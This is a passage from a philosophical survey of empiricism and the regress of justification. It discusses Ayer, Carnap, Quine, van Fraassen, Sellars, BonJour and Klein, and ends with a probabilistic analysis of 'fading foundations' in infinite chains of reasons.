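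The nineteenth-century British philosopher John Stuart Mill chose the first option. He held that the truths of arithmetic are generalisations from experience, and that we think them necessary only because so many instances support them. Ayer replies that if you counted what you took to be five pairs of objects and got nine, you would say that you had miscounted, that someone had taken an object away, or that two of them had merged. You would never say that twice five is sometimes nine. The chemists responded to the missing quart in the same way, and a radical empiricist can also explain this response. Ayer admits that he has to be "somewhat dogmatic" in rejecting Mill.

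Ayer holds that the truths of logic and mathematics have no factual content because they are analytic. He calls a proposition analytic when its validity depends solely on the definitions of its symbols. We have to watch ants to learn whether some of them keep slaves, but anyone who understands "either", "or" and "not" can see that either some ants are parasitic or none are, and learns nothing about ants from it. Ayer also treats the axioms of a geometry as definitions and its theorems as their consequences, so Euclid's geometry and its rivals are all true if they are consistent. Whether physical space fits one of them is a question for physicists. Mathematics can still surprise us, because nobody takes in all the consequences of a set of definitions at once.

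The account is less convincing about colours. According to Ayer, when we say that one part of a thing cannot have two colours at once, we merely record our decision to call differently coloured expanses different parts. That explains why we count two parts when a red patch borders a green one, but not why a single part couldn't be both colours throughout. A rationalist will say that Ayer's rule serves us well because we already see that this can't happen.

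### What the verification principle requires

Ayer adopts the verification principle for every other sentence. In its first form, the principle is that a sentence states a fact to someone only if that person knows what observations would lead them to accept it as true or reject it as false. In 1936 nobody could look at the far side of the moon, but people knew what they would have to see to settle whether it had mountains. By contrast, Ayer could think of no observation that would bear on a remark he picked at random from the metaphysician F. H. Bradley, that the Absolute "enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". He concluded that the remark is neither true nor false.

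Some members of the Circle had held that a factual sentence is meaningful only if observation could prove it conclusively. Ayer rejected this because it would make "arsenic is poisonous" meaningless, since that sentence covers more cases than anyone could check. He also rejected Karl Popper's proposal that experience must be able to refute a factual sentence conclusively. A failed prediction never conclusively refutes a hypothesis, since the conditions of the test may not have been what we thought. Ayer therefore required only that some possible observation be relevant to whether the sentence is true.

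"Relevant" was too vague, and Ayer's attempt to make it exact failed. He proposed that a statement is verifiable if, together with other premises, it implies an observation that those premises do not imply alone. But take "The Absolute is lazy" and add the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white". Together they imply "This is white", which the added premise does not imply alone, so "The Absolute is lazy" counts as verifiable. The same method works for any statement. Ayer admitted this in the introduction to the second edition (1946) and restricted the extra premises to ones that are analytic or already verifiable. In 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that this version still excludes almost nothing, because for any statement, either it or its denial counts as verifiable.

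Even a version of the principle that worked would not by itself rule out rationalism, because the principle concerns what sentences mean, and rationalism is a view about what justifies beliefs. The claim that no surface is red and green all over meets the principle's standard, since seeing such a surface would refute it. A rationalist can agree that the claim is testable and still hold that reflection justifies it without any test. Ayer thought that a priori knowledge of facts would contradict his principle, but that conclusion also requires the assumption that only observation can support a testable claim.

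The principle also depends on induction, since it counts a sentence as verifiable if experience could make it probable. Ayer did not try to prove that past experience makes anything probable, and thought it irrational to demand a guarantee where none is available. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, remarks that Hume's problem became urgent for the logical empiricists partly because they had renounced a priori claims of the kind Kant made.

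### Applying the principle to itself

According to Ayer's 1946 version of the principle, a statement is literally meaningful if and only if it is either analytic or empirically verifiable. Critics asked which of the two the principle itself is.

1. Suppose it is analytic. Then anyone who denies it contradicts herself. But a person who thinks that Bradley's remark means something, though no observation bears on it, does not seem to contradict herself as she would by saying that some bachelors are married.
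2. Suppose it is empirically verifiable. Then it is a hypothesis, presumably about which sentences people find meaningful. A. C. Ewing and W. T. Stace, two critics whom Ayer cites, took it that way. But the evidence is against it, since people translate metaphysical sentences and argue about what follows from them.
3. Suppose it is neither. Then by its own standard it is neither true nor false, and it gives nobody a reason to reject anything.

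So the principle seems to be either false or self-defeating. (The American philosopher George Bealer later brought a charge of self-defeat against radical empiricism too.)

One response is to accept that the principle is itself nonsensical. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose early work influenced the Circle, ended his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) by calling his own propositions nonsensical, a ladder to throw away after climbing it. Sextus had said much the same of the sceptics' formulas. Ayer rejected this response, saying that he did not have to talk nonsense himself to show that others do. He thought his position safer than Kant's because he claimed to rely only on a rule of language, while a critic can ask how Kant knows the limits of the human mind without having gone past them.

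### Ayer's reply: a definition

If the principle is a rule of language, someone must have laid it down. In 1946 Ayer said he wanted it regarded as a definition. This answers the charge that the principle fails its own standard. If Ayer introduces "literally meaningful" as a term and defines it as "analytic or empirically verifiable", the principle follows from the definition and is therefore analytic.

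The drawback of treating the principle as a definition is that it binds only those who adopt it. A metaphysician can agree that her statements lack literal meaning in Ayer's sense and go on making them. Ayer accepts that anyone is free to adopt a different criterion, which may match another ordinary use of "meaning". He adds that his definition is not "entirely arbitrary", because a statement that fails it could not be understood in the way people habitually understand scientific and common-sense statements.

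That addition makes a claim about how people understand things, so it needs evidence. The claim may well be true, but it shows only that metaphysics differs from science, as most metaphysicians would agree. Ayer concedes that no metaphysician is likely to yield to it. He still defends the principle as a rule of method, but says that eliminating metaphysics also requires detailed analysis of particular metaphysical arguments. A reader can do that analysis without the principle, and some of the arguments may turn out to be good.

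### Carnap's reply: a proposal

Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Circle, had already stopped treating empiricism as an assertion. In *Testability and Meaning*, published in two parts in 1936 and 1937, he prefers not to say "all knowledge is empirical" and instead proposes that the language of science should admit synthetic sentences only if they have a suitable connection with possible observations.

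Carnap distinguishes four versions of the requirement, which come from two choices. The first is whether we must know a method for testing a sentence, or whether it is enough that some possible observations would confirm it. The second is whether observations must be able to confirm the sentence as fully as they confirm a plain report about an observable thing, or whether partial confirmation is enough. Requiring full confirmation excludes universal laws of nature. Carnap recommends the most liberal version, which he thinks is still strict enough to exclude metaphysics about what lies beyond experience. Scientists may choose a stricter version, and he says the objections to doing so are practical, because a stricter language is inconvenient but not false.

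Carnap offers his principle as a proposal, which is neither true nor false and so need not be analytic or testable. By the same reasoning, a language that admits some sentences on the strength of rational insight is no more mistaken than the stricter languages. Carnap can call it inconvenient, but he can no longer say that the rationalist has a false belief about the sources of knowledge, because he has stopped asserting the opposite belief.

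*Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (Carnap, 1950) extends the idea to disputes about what exists. When people want to talk about a new kind of thing, such as numbers, they introduce a framework of new expressions with rules for using them. Within the framework, they can ask whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred and answer by logic. Philosophers ask whether there really are numbers at all, before accepting the framework. Carnap says he can't think of any evidence that both a believer in numbers and an opponent would regard as relevant. He concludes that their question is really a practical one about whether to adopt this way of talking, and that an answer can be more or less useful but not true or false.

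The dispute between rationalists and empiricists looks much the same. Rationalists cite how obvious it is that nothing is red and green all over, and empiricists deny that obviousness is evidence about surfaces. If Carnap is right about numbers, then perhaps this dispute also concerns which rules to adopt. But judging rules by their usefulness requires evidence. Carnap grants that how well a language serves its purpose is a factual question, which we answer from experience. He says, for instance, that if investigators confirmed that a ball had moved out of a sealed box at a séance, physicists might do well to describe space with four coordinates instead of three.

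An empiricist who recommends the empiricist language because it has worked is relying on experience and on the inference that it will keep working. She is using her method to justify itself, though the language could have failed this test by working badly. But a rationalist who wants to know what must be so has a different purpose, and success in predicting observations doesn't show that the language serves it.

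Philosophers still disagree about what a framework is. Matti Eklund takes it to be a language such as English, so asking a question within a framework is just asking it in that language. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, disputes this, and Eklund has replied that Broughton's interpretation does not work. The disagreement matters for the status of empiricism because, if English is a framework, rationalists and empiricists who both speak English already share one, and "Does reason justify any beliefs about the world?" is an ordinary question that one side answers wrongly. Carnap's retreat to proposals would then not resolve the dispute. Carnap's text gives some support to a narrower reading on which the two sides use different frameworks, since he says that accepting the language of things means accepting rules for testing statements as well as for forming them.

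### Quine's regress

Both replies assume that the truths of logic come from our decisions about language. Quine attacked this assumption in "Truth by Convention" (1936). He allowed for the sake of argument that mathematicians can define their terms in the vocabulary of logic, so that mathematics becomes abbreviated logic. But abbreviating a truth does not make it true, so the conventionalist must still explain the truths of logic. And if some logical principles hold independently of convention, Quine says, "we should not scruple to admit a few more" (quoted in Fox 2010, *Quine's Master Argument*), which would help the rationalist's case.

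Quine suggests how conventions might do the work. Start with "if", "not" and "every" as meaningless marks, and give them meaning by decreeing which sentences containing them are true. If we could decree each truth of logic separately, there would be no difficulty. But there are infinitely many, so we need general conventions that cover infinitely many sentences each. One such convention, which we can call M, corresponds to modus ponens:

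(M) Whatever sentences *x* and *y* may be, if *x* is true and "if *x* then *y*" is true, then *y* is true.

Let A be "If it is raining, then it is raining", and let B be "Either it is raining or it is not". Suppose our conventions have already made both A and "If A then B" true. We want to show that these conventions also make B true.

1. A is true, and "If A then B" is true.
2. By M, if A is true and "If A then B" is true, then B is true.
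3. So B is true.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 by modus ponens. But M was supposed to be what makes modus ponens correct, so we have to apply M to this step. Call step 1 P, and call "B is true" Q. Step 2 then has the form "if P then Q". Under M, if P and "if P then Q" are both true, then Q is true. They are both true, so Q is true. This last inference is modus ponens again, and applying M to it requires yet another modus ponens inference. Step 2 has a similar problem, because it moves from "whatever sentences" to two particular ones, so we would also have to apply a convention governing "whatever". Quine refers to Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, in which a tortoise traps Achilles in a regress of this kind.

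Fox, who thinks the argument decisive, separates two difficulties it raises. We need logic to draw consequences from the conventions, and we need to understand words such as "if" and "whatever" before we can state the conventions. The second difficulty would remain even if someone else worked out all the consequences for us.

Quine considers the reply that people may follow conventions in the way they talk and put them into words only later, as people speak grammatically before anyone writes a grammar. Nobody would then have to infer anything from a stated rule. Quine grants that this fits what we do, but asks what we add by saying that we follow conventions here, rather than just that we firmly accept the truths of logic. Recent defenders of conventionalism answer that linguists explain a great deal by crediting speakers with rules they have never stated, so an appeal to unstated rules can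 explain something.

This seems a fair answer to the regress, though it gives the empiricist less than she wanted. It might explain why we all reason by modus ponens, but an argument that the rule is reliable would still have to use that rule or something like it. Fox also reports that defenders such as Carnap could dismiss Quine's criticism by saying that the claim that logic is analytic is itself analytic, but this defends the claim by applying it to itself.

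Quine also objected in the same essay that decrees can make any body of statements "true by convention". We could decree that nothing is later than itself, then do the same for the statements of physics, revising our decrees whenever an observation made them awkward. So the fact that we could adopt logic by convention doesn't distinguish it from science. We hold on to logic more firmly than to physics, but Quine thought this might be only a difference of degree. He later rejected the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths altogether.

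### Van Fraassen: empiricism as a stance

In *The Empirical Stance* (2002), the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen defends a broader form of Carnap's thought that empiricism is not an assertion. He argues that being an empiricist can't consist in believing some thesis E, such as that experience is our only source of information about the world. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that being an empiricist consists in believing E.
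2. Empiricists reject metaphysics, and E is supposed to be their reason for rejecting it.
3. Empiricists also take empirical science as their model of inquiry, and in science people may dispute any factual thesis.
4. E is a factual thesis, since it says where our information comes from.
5. So empiricists must treat the denial of E as a legitimate hypothesis.
6. But metaphysicians deny E. So empiricists cannot use E to rule them out from the start.

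The argument succeeds against someone who wants to dismiss rationalism before any inquiry, but it is weaker against an empiricist who treats E as a well-supported hypothesis. She can let rationalists dispute E and still think they are wrong, just as chemists do with people who deny that atoms exist. But her evidence for E will come from experience, as Hume's evidence for the copy principle did, and rationalists will call that circular.

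Van Fraassen concludes that empiricism is a stance, a cluster of attitudes, commitments and values that may include some beliefs but is not just a set of beliefs. The empirical stance includes admiration for science as a way of inquiring, a readiness to give up any factual belief, and impatience with explanations that postulate hidden realities. He thinks materialism is a stance too. Physicists have repeatedly changed their account of matter, and materialists have changed their beliefs to match without ceasing to be materialists.

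A stance cannot be false, so it cannot be false by its own standard, but it seems that nobody can show it to be wrong either. Van Fraassen partly welcomes this, because he holds that rationality forbids little more than incoherence, and that people who reason equally well may end up with different beliefs. He can criticise a stance whose parts conflict, but to a rationalist whose stance is coherent he can say only that he does not share it.

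Cintora Gomez's thesis, *Can the basic principles of rationality be defended rationally?* (2002), argues that if rationality means every position is open to criticism, it leads to paradox when applied to itself, and that a theory of rationality needs some minimal dogmatism. Van Fraassen can reply that openness is a policy he follows, not a position he asserts. This avoids the paradox but doesn't explain why someone with a different policy should change it.

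The later debate has largely been about this last problem. In *Scientific Ontology* (2017), Anjan Chakravartty accepts that several incompatible stances towards science can be rational, and thinks that people who hold them can still learn by comparing their values. In *Stance Pluralism, Scientology and the Problem of Relativism*, Ragnar van der Merwe replied that this is too permissive, because it gives no grounds for excluding a stance that supports the practices of Scientology.

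A Scientologist's stance may be easier to criticise than it looks, because it includes beliefs about what the Church's procedures do for people. Trials could count against those beliefs, unless the stance also requires followers to disregard the trials. BonJour's rationalism is harder to criticise in this way. He accepts the results of experiments and adds only that reflection justifies some further beliefs, so no experiment need count against his view. To change BonJour's mind, an empiricist has to start from something they both value, such as being able to find out when they are wrong, and argue that relying on reflection makes this too difficult.

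## Knowledge without foundations

Empiricists who want to stop the regress of reasons usually stop it at experience. Schlick, for example, thought that a person who understands her own words cannot be wrong when she sincerely reports what she is seeing at that moment. Such reports would support the rest of science and need no support themselves. From the 1950s on, several philosophers doubted that any report or experience could do this, and tried to explain how people can have justified beliefs without a stopping point.

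### Sellars on the given

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars used the phrase "Myth of the Given" for the idea that experience supplies knowledge that depends on no other knowledge. Sellars (1956), in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, begins with sense-datum theories, on which we are directly aware of items such as a patch of red, and only indirectly of physical objects. These theories treat the sensing of the patch as a foundation for knowledge. But Sellars points out that what we know are facts, such as the fact that the patch is red, and a patch is not a fact. He then lists three claims that most sense-datum theorists would like to accept:

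1. Anyone who senses a red patch knows, without inference, that the patch is red.
2. Nobody has to learn how to sense red patches.
3. People do have to learn how to know that a thing is of a certain kind.

These claims cannot all be true. A theorist who gives up claim 1 can still say that knowledge requires sensations, but not that having a sensation is knowing something. Giving up claim 2 separates sense data from ordinary sensations such as tickles and itches, which newborns have. Giving up claim 3 is awkward for empiricists, who have mostly held that we learn to classify things.

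BonJour later turned this into a more general dilemma, which Howard-Snyder, in *BonJour's 'Basic Antifoundationalist Argument'*, sets out roughly as follows.

1. An experience either represents the world as being a certain way or it does not.
2. If it does, it needs justification, as a belief does.
3. If it does not, it cannot help to justify a belief.
4. An experience can stop the regress only if it helps to justify a belief and needs no justification itself.
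5. So no experience can stop the regress.

Howard-Snyder rejects step 2. Someone who imagines life as a monk is in a state that represents the world in a certain way, but she doesn't have to justify it, and the same is true of wondering and hoping. A belief needs justification because the believer is committed to its truth, and merely having an experience involves no such commitment. BonJour could answer that this makes experience too much like imagination, which gives us no reason to believe anything. But visual illusions suggest that there is a state between imagination and belief. Two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows that they are equal. Her experience presents them as unequal, but she isn't unreasonable, because she does not accept that they are.

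Others reject step 3. Hamraz argues that Sellars wrongly assumed that sense contents can justify a belief only if they entail it. Reliabilists go further and say that a perceptual belief needs only a reliable origin, whether or not the experience also gives the believer a reason.

So I do not think the dilemma rules out experience as a foundation, but foundationalists still have to explain which beliefs a given experience supports and why.

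### Observation that depends on other knowledge

Sellars thought observation could still yield knowledge. McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, stresses that Sellars's target was traditional empiricism, on which experience yields knowledge without presupposing any other knowledge of the world. In Sellars's account, a person who says "This is green" expresses knowledge only if such reports, made by her in normal light, are a reliable sign of green things and she knows that they are. A thermometer reliably indicates the temperature but knows nothing, because it cannot give its reliability as a reason.

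This seems to start a new regress. We would expect her to have learned from earlier observations that her reports are reliable, but those observations would have been knowledge only if she already knew that her reports were reliable, and so on back to infancy. Sellars answers that she needs this general knowledge now but did not need it when she made the earlier reports. As a small child she had only learned to say "green" in front of green things. Today she can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence, although at the time she did not know what she now remembers. So she gained her first piece of observational knowledge together with a good deal of other knowledge, after years of training that involved no knowledge.

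This stops the temporal regress. But her evidence that she is reliable is her memories of getting colours right, and she must trust her eyes and memory to use it, so her argument is epistemically circular. The account also implies that a two-year-old who says "green" at the right moments does not know that anything is green, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

Sellars accepted that observation and general knowledge depend on each other. He rejected the pictures of knowledge as an elephant standing on a tortoise and as a serpent with its tail in its mouth. He held that empirical knowledge is rational because it is a self-correcting enterprise that "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". A method can fail this standard, since some methods allow no correction. Still, a person who corrects one belief by relying on others has shown only that it conflicts with them, and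 needs a further reason to think that such corrections tend towards the truth.

### Quine on what an experiment tests

Quine had argued in 1936 that convention cannot be the source of logical truth. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he also attacked the assumptions that there is a real division between analytic and synthetic truths and that each statement about the world has its own set of experiences that would count for or against it.

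Frege's test for analytic truth relies on synonyms, so Quine asks what makes two expressions synonymous. They might be synonymous if we can always swap one for the other without making a true sentence false. But suppose every creature with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa. Then we can swap "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" in ordinary descriptions of animals without making a true sentence false, though the phrases differ in meaning. We can tell them apart with the word "necessarily", since creatures with hearts don't necessarily have kidneys. But Quine thinks we understand this use of "necessarily" only if we already understand "analytic", so he concludes that the explanation is circular.

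H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that we often cannot define a word without using others from the same family, and that this does not show that the word is empty. If someone says that a neighbour's three-year-old child understands Russell's theory of types, we don't believe it, but we know what it would be like for it to be true. If someone says that the child is an adult, we don't know what the speaker means. This is a good reply to the charge that the analytic–synthetic distinction is unintelligible, but a weaker defence of moderate empiricism, which needs the distinction to explain how we know all of logic and mathematics.

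Quine also argues that we test beliefs in groups, a view called holism. A hypothesis yields a prediction only with the help of many other beliefs about the instruments, the conditions and the mathematics. When the prediction fails, we can deduce that some belief in the group is false, but not which one. We could keep any one belief by changing enough of the others, or even by claiming to have hallucinated. We could also give up any belief, and Quine mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the logical law that every statement is either true or false. In practice we prefer the smallest change that leaves the whole theory simple. A radical empiricist can use this preference to explain why chemists did not revise arithmetic when two quarts and two quarts of liquid made less than four.

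If Quine is right, no beliefs are foundations, because even our observations and our logic can be revised in light of our other beliefs. BonJour objected that the standards for revising beliefs, such as simplicity and keeping changes small, must then be open to revision too. Whenever a belief we like fails these standards, we could drop the standards instead, and defending them by appealing to those same standards would be circular.

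Casullo (2000), in *The Coherence of Empiricism*, replies that rationalists have the same difficulty. Most of them now admit that rational insights can be mistaken and that we correct them by further insights. So a rationalist who finds that two insights conflict could keep both by revising the insight that they conflict. She will say that this third insight is better justified than the other two, but a holist can also say that some beliefs are better justified than others.

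Holism alone does not show that nothing is justified a priori, because a belief can have a priori support and still be open to revision. A person may be justified by reflection in believing an axiom about sets and later learn, as mathematicians did from Russell's paradox, that she has to give it up. To reach that conclusion about the a priori, Quine must also hold that a belief's only support is its place in a theory that fits experience.

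### Epistemology as a part of science

In "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969) Quine asked what remains for epistemologists to do. Empiricists had wanted to deduce the truths of science from truths about sensation. Quine thought this had been hopeless since Hume, because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed. "The Humean predicament", he wrote, "is the human predicament". Empiricists had also wanted at least to translate statements about bodies into statements about sensation, and Carnap tried to show how in 1928. Holism explains why this failed too. A single statement about a body usually implies nothing about what anyone will experience until we add other parts of our theory, so it has no translation of its own.

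Quine proposed instead that we study how people actually get from sensory stimulation to a theory of the world. This would make epistemology a branch of psychology, and so of natural science. Earlier philosophers had avoided this approach as circular, since it uses science to study the basis of science.

1. It is viciously circular to use science if the aim is to prove that science is sound to someone who accepts none of it.
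2. That proof would have to start from sensation alone, and nobody can deduce science from sensation.
3. So we should give up that aim, and what remains is to understand how observation is connected with science.
4. When we only want to understand something, we may use whatever we know about it.

An eye doctor, similarly, uses her eyes to study eyes, and nobody accuses her of circular reasoning. Quine added in the 1970s that the sceptic's doubts themselves come from science. For example, we call the bent look of a stick in water an illusion because we have beliefs about sticks and water. Barry Stroud replied that a sceptic can use science without accepting it. She can argue that if science is right about how little information reaches our senses, people could have had the same information in a quite different world. Science itself would then give us reason to doubt that we know which world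 we are in.

Step 3 is the most controversial. In 1988 Jaegwon Kim objected that Quine had changed the subject from which beliefs are justified, the epistemologist's question, to what causes them, the psychologist's. After a run of red numbers at roulette, a gambler believes that black is due and a statistician believes that the odds have not changed. A psychologist can explain both beliefs equally well, but we can't tell from the explanations alone which one is reasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* describes this as a disagreement about the purpose of the concept of justification. On one model, a theory of justification guides people in choosing what to believe. On the naturalistic model, it draws on psychology to describe how well our ways of forming beliefs work.

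Quine later replied that he had not abandoned normative epistemology, which he called "a branch of engineering" because it uses scientific findings to recommend ways of reaching the truth, much as engineers use physics to recommend ways of building bridges. On this view, anyone who wants to predict the wheel should reason like the statistician rather than the gambler, because casino records show that black is no more frequent after a run of red. But this doesn't justify relying on records in general, because any evidence that records are a good guide will consist of more records.

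So Quine's position supports itself. That support has some value, because scientists might have found that human senses are hopelessly unreliable, which would have been a reason to doubt the observations on which science rests. But it gives a sceptic no reason to start trusting science, and Quine did not claim that it does.

### BonJour's coherentism

Before he became known as a rationalist, BonJour tried to give a stronger answer. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) he argued that a person is justified in a belief only if she has a reason to think it is likely to be true, and that therefore no belief about the world can be basic. Suppose you see a cup and believe there is a cup in front of you. To be justified, you must have a reason of the form "This belief has feature F, and beliefs with feature F are usually true". You must also be justified in believing both parts of that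 reason, and at least one of them is empirical. So your belief about the cup rests on another empirical belief and is not basic.

Howard-Snyder objects that this requirement applies to every belief, including the belief that your belief about the cup has feature F. To be justified in that belief, you must believe that it too has feature F, and so on. By the fourth step the sentence stating the belief is barely intelligible, and nobody could consider most of the later ones. BonJour replied that the reasons can be tacit, but people do not hold, even tacitly, a belief that is too complex for anyone to grasp. If we cannot meet the requirement, we have no justified beliefs, and so we are not justified in believing the premises of BonJour's argument. Howard-Snyder therefore calls the argument self-defeating. BonJour also suggested that he had meant the requirement only for supposedly basic beliefs.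 That would stop the series, but it is hard to see why other beliefs should be exempt.

In the positive part of the book, BonJour argues that if no belief is basic, beliefs are justified together, by belonging to a system whose parts support and explain one another. But a good novel is coherent too, so he also requires the system to have a source of new information. Many of our beliefs simply come to us, without inference or choice, as when you look at a desk and find yourself believing that there is a red book on it. A system can justify beliefs only if it implies that many beliefs of this kind are reliable, so that, unlike a novel, it may have to be revised when they conflict with it.

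BonJour also saw that he needed an argument that such a system is likely to be true. The argument runs roughly like this.

1. We do not choose beliefs that simply come to us, so we cannot select them to fit what we already believe.
2. If they had nothing to do with the world, they would probably soon conflict with one another and with the rest of the system.
3. So if a system takes in many such beliefs and stays coherent for a long time, something must explain this.
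4. The best explanation is that the things these beliefs are about regularly cause them, so that most of them are true.

The conclusion is about the world, so BonJour could not defend step 4 by appealing to experience without assuming that coherent beliefs are true. He held instead that we know a priori which explanation is more probable. His account of how experience justifies beliefs therefore depends on rationalism, and anyone who rejects rationalism will think step 4 itself needs support.

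A rationalist may also doubt step 4, because Descartes's demon would explain the coherence of our beliefs equally well. BonJour answered that a demon could have given us many kinds of beliefs, and was unlikely in advance to choose ones that fit together so well. If we add that the demon wants our beliefs to be coherent, we have adjusted the hypothesis to suit the evidence. A critic can raise the same objection to the ordinary hypothesis. A world could contain many kinds of creatures, and it is not obviously probable in advance that it would contain ones whose beliefs usually match it.

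There is a simpler reason to doubt that coherence makes beliefs likely to be true. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield described a detective who has strong evidence that a suspect committed a murder, but also reports from reliable witnesses who saw him far away at the time. She can make her beliefs more coherent by adding that the suspect has an identical twin, whom the witnesses saw. But the larger set of beliefs is less likely to be true as a whole, because it includes an extra claim that might be false.

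Coherence supports beliefs more strongly when they come from independent sources. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a certain man is guilty, and each of five independent witnesses is twice as likely to name him if he is guilty as if he is not. The odds of his guilt start at 1 to 9, and each witness who names him doubles them. One witness would raise the probability of his guilt only to about 0.18, but if all five name him, the odds become 32 to 9, a probability of about 0.78. If each witness were equally likely to name him whether or not he was guilty, the odds would stay at 1 to 9 even if a hundred agreed. So agreement can strengthen the support that beliefs already have, but it cannot create support where there was none. The coherentist therefore has to give our spontaneous beliefs at least a little credibility of their own, which is nearly all that a moderate foundationalist asks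 for.

BonJour gave up coherentism about empirical beliefs. In a later profile, quoted on The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*, he wrote of "radical changes" in his views about empirical reasons, while his views about a priori reasons stayed much the same. His coherentism had faced a difficulty from the start, because coherence gives you a reason to trust your beliefs only if you know what they are. Coherence cannot justify your beliefs about what you believe, because you need those beliefs to check for coherence. In 1985 he had said that we must simply presume we have a roughly correct idea of what we believe.

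His later view is a Cartesian foundationalism that does not require certainty. To answer his own dilemma about experience, he came to think that being in a conscious state involves being aware of its content, and that this awareness is part of the state, not a separate judgement that would need support. On this view, I can compare a belief about my experience with the experience itself and see that the belief fits.

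Ernest Sosa, who debated BonJour in their joint book *Epistemic Justification* (2003), tested BonJour's view with an old example. When I look at a hen with forty-eight speckles, all of them may appear in my experience, but I am not justified in believing that I see forty-eight. If there are three, I am justified in believing that I see three. Something besides the experience must make the difference, and Sosa thinks it is my ability to reliably recognise three speckles but not forty-eight. BonJour could say that I do not see that the belief fits the experience in the case of forty-eight, but he would then have to explain what seeing this involves.

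### Klein's endless reasons

Foundationalists and coherentists agree that a chain of reasons cannot go on forever. Klein, who gave the detective example, has argued since the late 1990s that it can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, an infinite regress counts against a theory only if it reveals some other fault in the theory or is objectionable in itself. Some regresses seem harmless. Isaac had a father, who had a father, and we do not need to reach a first father to understand how Abraham begot Isaac. Other regresses seem to leave something unexplained. In an endless train with no locomotive, each carriage moves because the one in front of it moves, but that doesn't seem to explain why the train is moving. We need to know whether a chain of reasons is more like the line of fathers or the train.

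Klein's main argument begins with someone questioning a belief that is not evident. A foundationalist gives reasons until she reaches a belief she treats as basic. The questioner can then ask why beliefs of that sort are likely to be true. If she gives a reason, her reasons did not end with that belief. If she refuses, she is dogmatic in the way Agrippa's mode of hypothesis describes. A person who argues in a circle adds nothing new. Klein concludes that only someone who always has a further reason to offer can make the belief more credible without dogmatism.

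In *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, Turri replies that a foundationalist can do this equally well, and that foundationalism even has room for infinite chains. A witness who shows a photograph does seem to make her story more credible, even if she has not yet defended the reliability of cameras. If the questioner then asks about cameras, she can answer that too. Foundationalists claim only that some beliefs are justified without such answers, so they can allow people to give them.

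Aristotle objected that nobody can get through an infinite series. Klein replies by distinguishing the justification of a proposition from the justification of a person's belief in it. A proposition is justified for a person if an endless series of reasons, none of them repeated, is available to her. Her belief in it is justified if she has followed the series as far as the situation demands, and a doctor who is about to operate should follow it further than someone choosing an umbrella. Michael Bergmann objected that this leaves Klein with two bad options. If he says that the last belief the person reaches is unjustified, her other beliefs rest on an unjustified one. If he says that it must be justified by another belief she actually holds, she needs infinitely many beliefs.

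Endless chains of reasons are also too easy to invent. Someone could argue that there is at least one unicorn because there are at least two, that there are at least two because there are at least three, and so on. No reason repeats, and each, if true, would guarantee the one before it, but the chain gives us no reason to believe in unicorns. Klein can reply that these are not reasons anyone really has. He then needs an account of what makes something a reason, and he thinks infinitists can adopt whichever account turns out to be best. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, think this is too quick, because whether an endless chain makes sense may depend on what it is for one thing to support another. They treat support as a matter of probability, which lets them settle part of the dispute by calculation.

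### Lewis's shrinking product

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis, in *Mind and the World-Order* (1929), argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain.

1. To say that a belief about the world is probable is to say that it is probable given some reason.
2. So its probability is its probability given the reason, multiplied by the probability of the reason.
3. If the reason is only probable, its own probability is likewise a product, and so on.
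4. If the chain never reaches a certainty, we multiply numbers smaller than one without end, and the product shrinks to zero.

If each belief has a probability of 0.9 given the next, then ten steps leave about 0.35, and fifty leave about 0.005.

Hans Reichenbach, a logical empiricist who exchanged letters with Lewis about this from 1930, found the mistake in step 2. Suppose you believe a shop is open because its lights are on. Lewis's product gives the probability that the lights are on and the shop is open. But the shop might also be open with its lights off, and the probability that it is open has to include that case. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in 1948 and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis was not convinced. In 1952 he said he doubted that an endless chain could give a probability other than zero, and he challenged Reichenbach to prove that it could, but Reichenbach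 died the next year without doing so.

Peijnenburg published examples in *Infinitism Regained* (2007), and her book with Atkinson works the result out in full. Call the first belief A₀, its reason A₁, the reason for that A₂, and so on. Let *a* be the probability of each belief if its reason is true, and *b* its probability if its reason is false. A reason supports a belief only if *a* is greater than *b*. The probability of each belief is then

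P(Aₙ) = *a*·P(Aₙ₊₁) + *b*·(1 − P(Aₙ₊₁)) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)·P(Aₙ₊₁).

To find P(A₀), we replace P(A₁) by the same formula, then P(A₂), and so on. After *m* steps this gives

P(A₀) = *b*·[1 + (*a* − *b*) + (*a* − *b*)² + … + (*a* − *b*)ᵐ⁻¹] + (*a* − *b*)ᵐ·P(Aₘ).

Only the last term contains the probability of the ground, the belief Aₘ at the end of the chain. Unless *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the number (*a* − *b*) is less than one, so the last term shrinks to nothing as the chain gets longer. The sum in square brackets approaches 1/(1 − *a* + *b*), and so

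P(A₀) = *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*).

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, this is 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. The table shows how the probability of the first belief approaches 2/3 as finite chains get longer, both when the ground is certainly true and when it is certainly false.

| Steps from the ground | First belief, if the ground is certain | First belief, if the ground is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
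| 5 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". Its speed depends on the gap between *a* and *b*. In their example, a bacterium called Barbara has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if her mother had it and 0.02 if her mother did not. The limit is again 2/3, but the ground still makes a difference of about 0.74 after ten generations, compared with 0.03 in the table, and about 0.05 after a hundred.

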